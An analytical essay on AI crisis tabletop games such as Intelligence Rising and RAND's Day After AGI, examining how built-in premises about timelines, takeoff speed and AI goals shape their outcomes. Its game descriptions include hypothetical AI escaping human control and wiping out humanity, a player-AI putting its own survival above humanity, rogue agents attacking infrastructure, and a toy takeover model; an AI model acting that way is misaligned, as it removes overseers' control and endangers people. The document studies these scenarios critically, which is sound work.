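# How far the outcomes of AI crisis games depend on the premises built into them

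## What is fixed before an AI crisis game begins?

An AI crisis game is a tabletop exercise in which people take assigned roles, such as the US president or the head of an AI company, and spend a few hours discussing and deciding how to respond to an invented crisis involving advanced artificial intelligence. Think tanks, forecasters and academics have run such games since at least 2017, some to train officials and students, others to explore how a race to build powerful AI might go. The results appear in think-tank reports, academic journals and the press, often as statements about what governments and companies tend to do.

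Before anyone plays, the designers choose a date, an opening situation, how fast AI improves, and how the facilitator (the person who runs the session) will judge whether a move works. Anything they fix in this way is a premise of the game. Suppose one premise is that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, arrives within a year of the opening scene. The players who represent governments spend the afternoon negotiating a treaty, but the superintelligence arrives before they finish, and the designers report that governments ran out of time. Real governments might too. But if a treaty takes three years to negotiate, the players can't finish it in one, however well they play. A reader who knows only the ending can't tell whether the treaty was late because of the players' decisions or because of the one-year premise.

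The same doubt applies to real sessions. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* follows one run (a single playing of a game from start to finish) of Intelligence Rising, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers in Paris. The teams raced each other. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity. TIME's reporter also noted that the game's makers expect powerful AI within a few years, think it very likely to be dangerous, and have built both beliefs into the rules. We can't judge how much the players contributed to that ending without knowing what the makers had fixed before play began.

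### What counts as a tabletop exercise

EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* defines a tabletop exercise in emergency planning as an informal meeting where members of an emergency team talk through their roles and responses, usually with a facilitator's help. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places the tabletop exercise between the decision game and the full-scale wargame. In a decision game, which lasts an hour or two, the facilitator gives participants a prompt and asks what they would do and why, but their answers usually don't change the story. A full-scale wargame can run for more than a week and take a year to plan.

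In this kind of tabletop exercise, somebody must adjudicate, which means deciding the consequences of each move. The facilitator often does this alone, using rules, dice or judgement. If players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity, the designers can appoint separate adjudicators, whom wargamers call a white cell.

### Three formats

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario, informed in part by earlier exercises, in which AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems and reach superhuman ability by the end of 2027. According to its *About Us* page, the project's own exercise takes 8 to 14 people and four hours, and play starts partway through the scenario, in April 2027. At that point, a US company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best humans. China has stolen the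 system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs its own copy.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a run in which he played the AI. About a dozen people took part, including one who played the president, one who played the chief of staff and one who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI grew more capable every round at the pace set in *AI 2027*. The players chose how to respond. They could bargain, sabotage, hand power to the leading company or go to war, and the AI Futures Project has seen some of each across more than 30 runs.

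Intelligence Rising covers a longer period. Each round usually represents two years, and sessions often span ten to fourteen years of game time, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The game grew out of free-form role-plays at Oxford and Cambridge and became a structured game in 2019. Usually 8 to 12 people play, in four teams representing the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. A session takes four to five hours to play, as Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports.

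In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players can describe, and divides its research effort among projects. It can keep either choice secret. All teams commit before they learn what the others have done, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once, using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. Research follows a technology tree, a chart on which earlier discoveries unlock later ones. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version in which players rolled one die for each unit of research talent on a project to learn whether it succeeded.

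The teams choose which branch of the tree to fund, and they can invent products or institutions that the designers never thought of, but the top of the tree is set in advance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that research at the fourth and last level leads to what they call radically transformative AI, technology that changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A team may choose not to pursue research that far, but it cannot discover that radically transformative AI is impossible.

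The third format is Day After AGI, a series of games from RAND, a US policy research organisation. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person, though the definition is contested. Ten to 16 participants spend two hours in a simulated meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present one. In each of two turns, an expert briefs the participants, who discuss options prepared by their imaginary staffs and recommend a course of action to the president.

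*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one such scenario, Robot Insurgency. It opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. Whatever the participants recommend in the first turn, they learn in the second, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through digital systems worldwide. RAND calls the format a tabletop exercise, but in this respect it is closer to a decision game, because the participants' choices do not alter the next scene.

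RAND ran games in this format 52 times across nine scenarios in about a year, according to Rich Girven, who writes for the series. He described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND now reports hundreds of simulations on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page.

### Kinds of premise

The opening situation, or starting state, includes events that the players cannot undo. In the AI Futures exercise, one of these is the theft of the weights. The AI Futures Project says it chose this starting point because it considers it unlikely that any company's security will stop China in the near future, or that governments will step in before someone automates research engineering, and because it regards April 2027 as the last point in its scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. Players therefore cannot test whether good security would have kept the race from getting closer.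 In Intelligence Rising, theft is instead a decision the players make during the game. Teams steal secrets from one another in most runs, but they have to choose to do it, and the attempt can fail.

Designers also set the timeline (the dates at which AI reaches given levels of ability) and the takeoff speed (how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it). In the AI Futures exercise, both come from the published scenario. In 2020, Avin and colleagues listed Intelligence Rising's "sped-up timeline" among the game's limitations. They said they used it because they could not realistically role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100, and because it made sessions more dramatic. They say they point out this bias to players in every debrief, but people who read only about how a game ended will not see that caveat.

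A game also needs some way of settling whether its AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Adler rolled dice at the start and drew a character that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. RAND's designers decided the matter in the Robot Insurgency script, where the agents are out of control, have no known motives and do not communicate. In Intelligence Rising, nobody plays the AI, and a dice roll near the end typically settles whether the most advanced system is safe.

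The choice of actors and their powers determines who can oppose a move in the game. The designers of Intelligence Rising tried out many other roles in their early free-form games. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, players who could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern those who did had few moves and rarely affected the outcome. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a four-hour game, but it means that voters, courts and smaller countries can influence a run only through a team's imagination or the facilitator's narration. The cast in the Robot Insurgency runs was narrower still, consisting only of US officials. Participants argued over whether to work with China against the rogue agents or to mobilise against it in the Taiwan Strait, but no player could respond on China's behalf.

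Adjudication rules contain assumptions about how the world works. If a US team in Intelligence Rising tries to nationalise an AI company, the facilitator has to decide how hard that is and what the team must give up to do it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators differed on this question and on how to determine the safety of an advanced AI system. The Robot Insurgency exercise needs almost no adjudication because its second turn is scripted.

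The last fixed element is the stopping point. According to CSER, early, free-form runs of Intelligence Rising typically continued until radically transformative AI emerged. Every run completed under that rule includes the arrival of powerful AI, so the arrival alone is not evidence that powerful AI is hard to prevent. A stopping point also cuts off whatever might have followed. For example, a RAND session ends after the second recommendation, before anyone can see whether the advice would have helped.

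| Premise | AI Futures Project exercise | Intelligence Rising | RAND's Day After AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | April 2027; superhuman coder built, weights stolen | Near the present; states and companies compete to build advanced AI | A crisis 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise like today's |
| Timeline and takeoff speed | Taken from *AI 2027*; superhuman AI by the end of 2027 | Fast by design; exact dates depend on research choices and luck | Set by each scenario |
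| The AI's goals | Dice at the start; a player then acts on them | A safety roll near the end | Set by the script where the scenario needs them |
| Actors and powers | Individual roles, including the US president and the AI | Four teams with scores for budget and power | Senior US officials who advise the president |
| Adjudication | A facilitator guides the run | Facilitator's judgement, helped by scores and dice | Little or none; the next turn is already written |
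| End of the game | After about four hours, in most runs with superintelligence | Usually around the arrival of radically transformative AI | After two turns |
| Left open | What each character does | Policy actions, research choices, secrecy, alliances | What to recommend, and why |

### Endings and recommendations

These differences determine what kind of data a game can yield. The AI Futures exercise and Intelligence Rising produce endings, such as a war, a treaty, or an AI that does or does not obey its makers. If a run ends with an invasion of Taiwan, somebody judged that the players' actions would lead to it, and this causal claim is only as reliable as that judgment.

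RAND's sessions produce recommendations and the reasons behind them. In all four Robot Insurgency runs, participants wanted to know who had launched the attack, because the best response to China, terrorists or a rogue AI would rule out the best response to either of the others. They asked for faster ways to trace such attacks and for plans written in advance. These results depend on the crisis RAND chose to present, but not on a facilitator's guess about what would have happened next. The crises vary widely. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reports ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic from an AI-generated virus, where the needs are likely to be different.

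Time also works differently in the two kinds of data. In the AI Futures exercise, a clock runs while people talk. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months and a US company then claims to have already reached it. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Such an exercise can show what officials and analysts propose when they believe time is short, but it cannot show that a government ran out of time.

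The records also differ in quality. RAND assigns notetakers to each session, and its analysts compare the notes across runs. The published lessons of Intelligence Rising come from the recollections of three facilitators who also helped design the game, aided by written forms for 17 of the 43 runs. The AI Futures Project summarizes its runs on its website with words such as "most" and "sometimes", without counts, so readers cannot check from it how often an ending occurred or which moves led to it.

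## Can a game show anything that was not put into it?

This doubt is older than AI crisis games. RAND began running crisis games in the 1950s, with teams playing the American and Soviet governments in an invented confrontation. In 1964, three people at RAND debated the games' worth in internally circulated drafts. Robert Levine wanted analysts to stop using the games for research, while Thomas Schelling and William Jones defended them. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts that Levine thought the dispute still relevant 27 years later and had the whole exchange republished as *Crisis Games 27 Years Later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

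### Levine's objection and Schelling's reply

In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964) used three RAND games to look for common patterns of action in crises and to infer what forces the military would need. Levine attacked this sort of inference in *Crisis Games for Adults*.

Levine argued that too much in a crisis game is fake. A scenario set some years ahead needs a made-up past, which he called "ersatz history". The players are "ersatz people", since an analyst who plays the Soviet premier has had neither the premier's career nor his fears. If both the situation and the decision-maker are invented, the decision is poor evidence of what a real government would do. He doubted that it was even a good source of hypotheses.

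Levine also worried that games could mislead the people who play them and read about them. Someone who spends a day playing through one plausible crisis may come away thinking it probable, because they haven't played through any of the alternatives. He also warned that if a write-up uses language that could pass for a confirmed policy conclusion, readers may well take it for one.

Steven Adler titled his account of playing the AI in a crisis game *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. He may have learned from the other players how officials behave under pressure. But although the game was well designed, he couldn't have learned from it how likely an AI is to be misaligned, because a dice roll decided whether the AI in the game was misaligned.

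Schelling replied that a game can produce misunderstandings that solitary analysis can't, whether or not its ending is realistic. He defined a game as having at least two separate decision centres, neither of which knows the other's plans or has all of its information. Crises, he argued, are full of misread signals, bluffs, threats and guesses about what the other side has already decided. One analyst can't genuinely misunderstand himself, because he knows what he meant, and a team that works together has the same problem. Two teams in separate rooms can misunderstand each other without trying.

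His illustration was a picture puzzle with a hidden face. The person who drew the face can't judge how hard it is to find, because he already knows where it is. He has to show the picture to somebody else. A government that moves troops as a warning is in the same position, and so is an AI company that announces a pause and expects its rivals to believe it.

The example of the artist is a good answer to the charge that designers only get back what they put in. He put the face in himself, but he still learns something when a stranger misses it. The example is less convincing as an answer to the problem that players are only stand-ins for real people. One stranger's failure shows that a person can miss the face, but not how often people do, and the stranger may have little in common with the Soviet leadership.

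What the players are trying to do also affects what a game can show. Schelling noted in an earlier article, *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory*, that organisers may ask players to act as they believe the country would act, or as they believe it ought to act in its own interest. If players sign a treaty under the second instruction, that is some reason to think the treaty wise, but much less reason to expect countries to sign one.

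Jones answered the charge of ersatz history by proposing to start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. That might work for a quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, one of his examples, where the parties and their grievances were likely to last. It works less well for AI, because people disagree about tomorrow's equipment. RAND's Day After AGI games come close to Jones's proposal, but the designers still had to decide that the rogue agents in Robot Insurgency could exist.

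Jones (1985) later accepted, in *On Free-Form Gaming*, that such games can't adequately represent the many staffs at work in a real national crisis, rarely cover a crisis from beginning to end, and are hard to compare rigorously with one another. He thought a game could still be useful for study if informed people designed it and the players, between them, knew the subject. Such knowledge makes players more like the people they represent, but no player has experience of governing a country during the arrival of superintelligence.

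### Conclusions contained in the premises

Schelling returned to the subject in a 1987 essay, where he argued that strategists should play games because nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can draw up "a list of things that would never occur to him". The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes the line as a defence of structured economic analysis as well. The two readings are compatible, because people can be surprised by the consequences of their own assumptions.

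A conclusion can follow entirely from its premises and still be new to people. If birthdays fall evenly through the year, the chance that at least two people in a group of 23 share one is just over 50%. This follows from the number of people, the number of days and some multiplication, yet most people guess far too low when first asked.

Philosophers have had much the same argument about computer simulations. Noble, Bullock and Di Paolo (2000), in *Artificial Life*, raised the sceptic's question of whether simulations of lifelike systems add anything to biologists' existing formal methods. *Simulation Models as Opaque Thought Experiments* (Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock, 2000) describes how such a simulation can be understood either as a realistic copy of some system in the world or as a thought experiment carried out by computer. A reader can follow each step of an ordinary thought experiment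 from the assumptions to the result, but a simulation with thousands of interacting creatures is opaque. The programmer may have written every rule and still have to run the program and study what happened to find out what the rules imply.

In 2012 the philosopher Claus Beisbart argued that a computer simulation is an argument. The program and its starting values are the premises, the computer carries out the inference, and the output is the conclusion. On this account, people can learn from a simulation because they don't see everything that follows from what they already accept. In *The Computational Philosophy* (2021), Mayo-Wilson and Zollman recommend that philosophers use simulations for many of the purposes that thought experiments now serve, and they consider simulations better for some of them.

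Showing that a game's ending was already in its premises is not enough to dismiss the game, since the conclusion of every valid argument is also contained in its premises. A critic also has to ask whether anyone foresaw the ending and whether the premises are true. For example, people learn little when a treaty that needs three years fails in a one-year game, because the failure was predictable from the start.

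RAND's wargames about the Baltic states are a better case. *Successful Games Yield "A-ha Moments"* reports that players repeatedly realised that the Baltic capitals are so close to the Russian border that defending forces would have to be in place beforehand. An analyst with a map and marching speeds could have worked this out without a game, but the players hadn't. Anyone can check the distance. In an AI crisis game, the equivalent premise might be the takeoff speed, which can't be looked up.

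### What the players add

Two groups of players can start from the same situation, get the same dice rolls and still end up in different places, because no premise fixed what they would choose, whereas a computer simulation run twice with the same code, inputs and random numbers gives the same output. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, includes human players in the definition of a war game, so a program may help people play one but isn't a war game itself. *Forging Wargamers* similarly criticizes senior leaders who expect a wargame to work as an electronic oracle and grade their plans. Such a grade is of little use without people who understand how events led to it.

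A stipulated result follows from the premises alone, whatever the players do. An emergent finding arises from the players' choices, and the premises allow it but do not require it. In RAND's Robot Insurgency runs, the discovery that AI agents carried out the attack was stipulated, because it was in the script. The participants' disagreement over how to deal with China was emergent, because the script included the problem but did not specify a response.

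*Successful Games Yield "A-ha Moments"* also has an unusually clear example of an emergent finding. In a wargame about space, players took some actions to signal their intentions rather than for operational effect. The designers had left signalling out of their model, and knew they had to add it as soon as they heard the players explain. They could be sure the idea had come from the players because they knew what the model contained.

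Players can also depart from the habits of the institution around them. RAND's early defence intellectuals rarely discussed ethics, and their style of argument left almost no room for moral language. But people who played the Social Science Division's Cold War Game in the mid-1950s did make moral judgements, according to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021).

Other results are harder to classify. A participant in early crisis games told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the players often learned that promptness mattered more than scale. A platoon might be enough if it confronted the Soviets within 24 hours. After that the Americans would need a company, and after 72 hours something larger still. Perhaps the people playing the Soviets hesitated when they met troops early, which would make this an emergent finding. Or perhaps an umpire believed in prompt action and judged the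 moves accordingly. To classify the result, we'd have to know whether the players or an umpire decided that the platoon was enough.

### A toy model

A small calculation shows how the designers' premises and the players' choices combine. In this imaginary game, an AI takes over if it is misaligned and the players fail to pause its development. The designers choose the probability that the AI is misaligned, m, and roll dice before play to settle it. The players pause with probability q, which nobody chooses in advance. If they get no clues about the dice roll, they pause equally often whether or not the AI is misaligned, and the chance of a takeover is:

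m × (1 − q)

Suppose players pause in 30% of runs, so q is 0.3. One designer thinks misalignment is fairly unlikely and sets m at 0.2, so her game ends in takeover 14% of the time (0.2 × 0.7). Another thinks misalignment is likely and sets m at 0.8, so his game ends in takeover 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7). The takeover rate is four times as high in his game, though the players behaved identically in both.

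More runs wouldn't settle which designer is right. In a thousand runs, about 800 of the second designer's AIs would be misaligned, but only because his dice rolls made them so. The runs can provide evidence about q under the game's premises, but not about m. So a game that ends in takeover can't support the forecast that a designer took m from.

Even q is hard to estimate precisely. If players pause in three of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65%. With m at 0.8, the takeover rate could therefore be anywhere from about 28% to 75%. This calculation also assumes that the ten groups are independent and equally likely to pause, which may not be true if the same experts play in several of them.

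The two numbers may not be independent. Players who hear that the AI is probably misaligned may be more willing to pause. If raising m from 0.2 to 0.8 also raised q from 0.3 to 0.6, the takeover rate would rise from 14% to 32% rather than to 56%. A designer cannot calculate that change from the dice odds alone, and can only find it by giving the two premises to comparable groups and observing what they do. A designer who varies both premises and players can also work out how much each contributes to the difference between runs.

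Another premise implicit in the formula is that a pause works. If the facilitator decides that half of all pauses fail because a rival carries on in secret, then with m at 0.8 and q at 0.3 the takeover rate rises to 68%, although the players have again done nothing differently.

Any report of the pause rate needs to state the conditions under which the players chose, such as what they knew about the AI, how long they had and what they thought a pause would achieve, because the finding is conditional on them. PolicyEd, an educational site of the Hoover Institution, likewise says that wargames are valuable primarily for understanding behaviour and choices, not for providing better data about outcomes, and it warns designers against "baking in certain outcomes". In the toy model, q represents the players' choices, while the takeover rate depends on both q and the value of m that the designers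 picked.

### How far to trust the players' choices

Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, counts knowledge as valid if it matches the world closely enough to help solve problems there. He argues that war games can't give the confidence an engineer has in the calculations for a bridge, because too many important features of a war are unknown or poorly understood. The knowledge they produce is "indicative", meaning that at best it points to possibilities and some potential links between cause and effect. To get even that much, an analyst has to trace each event back to the combination of player decisions and umpire rulings that produced it.

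Learning from a game's outcome is easier in what Rubel calls a rigidly assessed game, where fixed rules govern movement, detection and combat. If the rules represent reality well, an analyst can start from the outcome and look for its causes. In a freely assessed game, umpires decide what happens. Sometimes the sponsors' objectives require a particular situation, and the umpires work backward to find a plausible way to reach it. Rubel thinks such games can reveal defects in a plan but can't show who would win. Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise both rely on a facilitator, so neither is rigidly assessed throughout, and their endings deserve less weight than the reasons players gave for their moves.

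Fixed rules create a different problem when chance plays a large part. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small Red force crushed a larger Blue fleet after a string of very lucky rolls, and a Blue player protested, "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" Rubel put the odds of five hits in a row at roughly three in ten thousand. Hundreds of runs would show how rare such a result is, but people play most war games only once. The same objection applies to a single run of an AI crisis game that ends on a safety roll.

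Sometimes the organisers make a choice that later looks like the players' own. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, American commanders were on the brink of a war in which they had to move quickly to avoid catastrophic casualties. A small group of experts working for the organisers played the national leadership above them. Under pressure from the game's directors, these experts made fast, aggressive decisions, which removed a likely source of delay and allowed the commanders to strike first and win an overwhelming victory. In the official report, the organisers praised the speed of networked command. Rubel, who had watched the game, thought the unrealistic national leadership invalidated this conclusion.

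Real players can also produce misleading results. Rubel observes that they tend to be more aggressive in games than in life, because nobody will die, no subordinate commander objects to being put in danger, and players don't have to plan for what happens after the last move. An AI crisis game shares most of these features. If a team deploys an AI that it doubts is safe, some of that recklessness may come from knowing that the consequences aren't real. In the toy model, this would make q lower in the game than in a real crisis.

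Rubel also doesn't count an event as a war game if the only data are what participants said. He considers it a discussion, which practitioners call a BOGSAT, for "Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table". RAND's Day After AGI sessions probably wouldn't qualify as war games by that standard. They wouldn't meet Schelling's definition either, since everyone sits on the same committee. They can still produce useful advice, but they can't produce the misunderstandings between rivals that Schelling valued.

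Some of what people learn in a game doesn't depend on the game's premises, though. In one homeland security game, a state emergency agency discovered that it had to request federal help formally and could not just expect it to arrive. This was a fact about the real federal government, so the agency could use it the next day, however unrealistic the disaster in the game was.

A game can also prompt a question that its sponsors would rather not hear. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese naval staff played through their plan, and someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were attacking the island, as happened in the battle. According to Rubel, the planners seem to have ignored the question. The plan depended on surprise, they had no time to start again, and they did not even order more searches in the area where an ambush could come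 from.

Rubel advises against treating a result as stronger evidence because it recurs across games. He describes a military organisation that gave more weight to results that came up more often, but its system mostly recorded the opinions of senior experts, and the same experts tended to attend one game after another. He would instead collect the particular lessons of each game and piece them together.

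The American government's Vietnam games of the 1960s are harder to reconcile with that advice. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that their findings stayed remarkably consistent even as the situation, the players and the design changed. In a 1962 game, the team playing the communist side said it meant to win even if that took years, while the American side's goal "appeared to be not to lose". The lesson drawn was that American troops, once sent, would stay for some time. The game took place two years before the Gulf of Tonkin incident led to a much larger American commitment.

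A result is better supported when games with different designs produce it than when one design produces it repeatedly, because a premise that differs between the games can't explain a result they share. The Vietnam games may still have shared an assumption, such as how well guerrilla attrition would work. Runs of the AI Futures exercise have much more in common because they share a published scenario. If many of them end the same way, the players may have converged on the same choices, or the scenario may have left them few other options.

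## How do the assumed dates and speed of AI progress limit the players?

A scenario that gives players little time can leave them few options. If AI improves on a fixed schedule, the designers decide how many months pass between the start of the game and superintelligence, and how many months each round represents. Dividing the first number by the second gives the number of rounds players have to make decisions before superintelligence arrives.

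The AI Futures exercise opens in April 2027, about nine months before superhuman AI, and in Adler's run each 30-minute round stood for a few months. If "a few months" means three, the players have about three rounds, or an hour and a half of talk, to change course. According to Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027*, research in the scenario has sped up so much by June that human researchers no longer contribute to it. On that count, players who spend the first round learning the situation start the second in July, after human researchers have stopped contributing.

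### Counting the rounds

Suppose two groups play the same crisis in three-month rounds. One group starts nine months before superintelligence arrives and gets three decisions, while the other starts 36 months before and gets twelve. In the first round, both groups decide to build an inspection regime under which American and Chinese inspectors check each other's data centres, and the facilitator rules that this takes 18 months. Superintelligence arrives when the regime is half built in the nine-month game, but 18 months after inspections begin in the 36-month game. Someone who compared only the endings would conclude that cooperation failed in one game and succeeded in the other, even though both groups made the same choice.

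In general, a measure that players start in month s, and that takes d months to complete, is ready in time only if

s + d ≤ T

where T is the number of months before superintelligence. The designers set T, and they or the facilitator set d. The players control only s. In the 36-month game they could argue for six rounds, start building in the seventh and still finish just as superintelligence arrives. In the nine-month game no value of s works.

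One-month rounds would give the nine-month group nine decisions instead of three and let it react sooner to a rival's moves, but the inspectors would still need 18 months. Shorter rounds don't speed up treaties, verification systems or legislation either, because most of the delay comes after somebody has decided to act. One of Intelligence Rising's two-year rounds would be long enough for the whole inspection regime, but the players couldn't respond to anything that went wrong while the inspectors were setting up.

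The speed of talks between players can also bias a game towards cooperation. The people playing the American and Chinese leaders are in the same building and may agree on a treaty in ten minutes. Unless the facilitator adds game time for negotiation, ratification and construction, the treaty will look much easier than it would be in reality. Readers therefore need to know how long the facilitator assumed each measure would take, as well as how fast the AI improved.

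When AI becomes powerful matters separately from how fast it improves afterwards. If the superhuman coder arrived in 2032 and superintelligence followed nine months later, the players would still get three rounds. But governments would have had five more years to train inspectors and develop ways of detecting hidden data centres, so the regime might take six months to set up instead of 18. The players get none of that benefit if the designer changes the date but leaves the rest of the world unchanged.

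A fast schedule also reduces the number of people whose decisions matter. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text of *AI 2027*, argued in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that if takeoff lasts about a year, there won't be time for a grassroots safety campaign or even for safety legislation. The outcome will then depend on a company's leaders, its safety researchers and any employees willing to object. He also argued that freely available AI models can't act as a check on the leading companies' superintelligence, because in the scenario they trail those companies by a year or two, which is as long as the whole takeoff. In a takeoff lasting ten years, the same lag would matter much less. If a game at the *AI 2027* pace ends with a handful of executives deciding everything, the pace may have produced that result, rather than the players' choices.

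Fixing the schedule can also take away the players' most direct response, which is to slow the AI down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several ways to do this, including monthly limits on capability increases and compulsory pauses at set levels of ability. People outside government can slow AI down too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) notes that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If the AI in a game improves at the forecast pace whatever anyone does, neither limits nor protests can slow it. The AI Futures exercise may be less rigid, since the AI Futures Project reports that most runs, but not all, end with superintelligence. In the remaining runs, players may have prevented or delayed it, or the four hours may have run out.

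### RAND's Two Moonshots

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise has no running clock, so participants had to form their own view of the timeline. In the six runs that Predd, Chessen and Smith describe, participants first heard of a 12-month Chinese AGI programme. They then heard that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support. The script doesn't require participants to believe that China can meet its deadline or that the company is right. Participants said they had to judge both claims before they could advise the president.

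Participants debated what was slowing the American companies. They often called for capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified proprietary, sensitive or even classified data that the government might share with the companies. This advice depends on a view of takeoff, because money and electricity matter most if AI progress requires more computing power, and less if AI systems can improve themselves on the chips a company already has.

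Participants also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting lead. Those who thought it would favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual processes. Their view on this also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI development but make a crisis with China harder to control. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or accelerating America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to trade some of the American advantage for an entente with China. Girven lists the ability to act on compressed timescales among the themes common to the six runs.

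Belief in a lasting first-mover advantage rests partly on assumptions about takeoff speed. A country three months behind has a slightly worse system if AI improves slowly, but it may be unable to catch up if AI makes several years' progress in those three months. Alexander imagines China learning that America will reach superintelligence three months ahead of it and considering strikes on American data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage. A mathematical model from RAND similarly treats the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the benefits a country expects from being first and the risks it perceives.

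Two Moonshots left takeoff speed open, so participants relied on their own beliefs about it. This makes the choice of participants a kind of premise. RAND chooses them for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge, as Smith and colleagues explain, and a group that expects a fast takeoff may recommend emergency measures without any prompting from the script. Because participants brought these beliefs with them, the runs can't show whether believing in a lasting lead made some people more aggressive or whether people who already favoured confrontation found the belief appealing.

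### How fast could takeoff be?

Experts disagree about takeoff speed, so a designer can't look it up, and a premise about it can do harm. The pace in *AI 2027* depends on an argument about bottlenecks, which Alexander sets out. Sceptics expect takeoff to last decades, because they think that AI can't improve quickly without more computing power and that factories and regulations will slow its spread through the economy. The scenario's defence is that about half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, which automated researchers could go on improving with the chips they have.

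The sceptics answer that finding better algorithms takes experiments, and experiments need chips. Some support comes from an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The *AI 2027* team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI assistants but no additional computing power, and most said somewhat faster. The team compounded small gains of this kind and arrived at a takeoff of about a year. In a game with three-month rounds, that gives players four decisions, whereas a takeoff lasting two decades would give them 80.

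Forethought's paper *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates the size of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software fast enough to make progress accelerate. Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, one of which is the limit on how efficient AI software can become. To estimate this limit, they interviewed people about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, then asked others to review the guesses. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the two accepted as fair the criticism that the true uncertainty about the limit is "way bigger" than their range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

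Ord examines the equation behind many such models:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's ability, k is a constant and r measures how strongly current ability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, ability grows exponentially. If r is below 1, it grows more slowly, and if r is above 1, it reaches infinity on a definite date. Nobody expects a real system to become infinitely capable, but the equation might describe a long stretch of progress before some limit stops it. Ord points out that the equation omits growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. For example, if the right-hand side is A log A, ability grows as a double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

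Ord also thinks that modellers have neglected the generation time, which is how long each round of using AI to help produce better AI takes. If every generation takes six months, ability can't reach infinity on a definite date, however large the jump from one system to the next. Such explosive growth requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, and Ord expects any faster-than-exponential period to end when developers can't make generations any shorter.

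Generation time matters a good deal in a game with three-month rounds. If a generation also takes three months, the players meet one new system per round and can learn from each before the next arrives. If it takes a week, 13 generations pass between one decision and the next.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong the feedback is now. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or computing power. In their model it can if this product is greater than 1:

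return to research × research gained from better AI × AI ability gained from better algorithms

Each term measures the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The return to research is estimated at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is estimated at about 6.5, with ability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one more point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

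Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. A rate of 15% per point would have required a roughly ninefold gain, and they think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

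On these numbers, the feedback can't yet sustain itself. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the authors believe the effect of each additional point is growing. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

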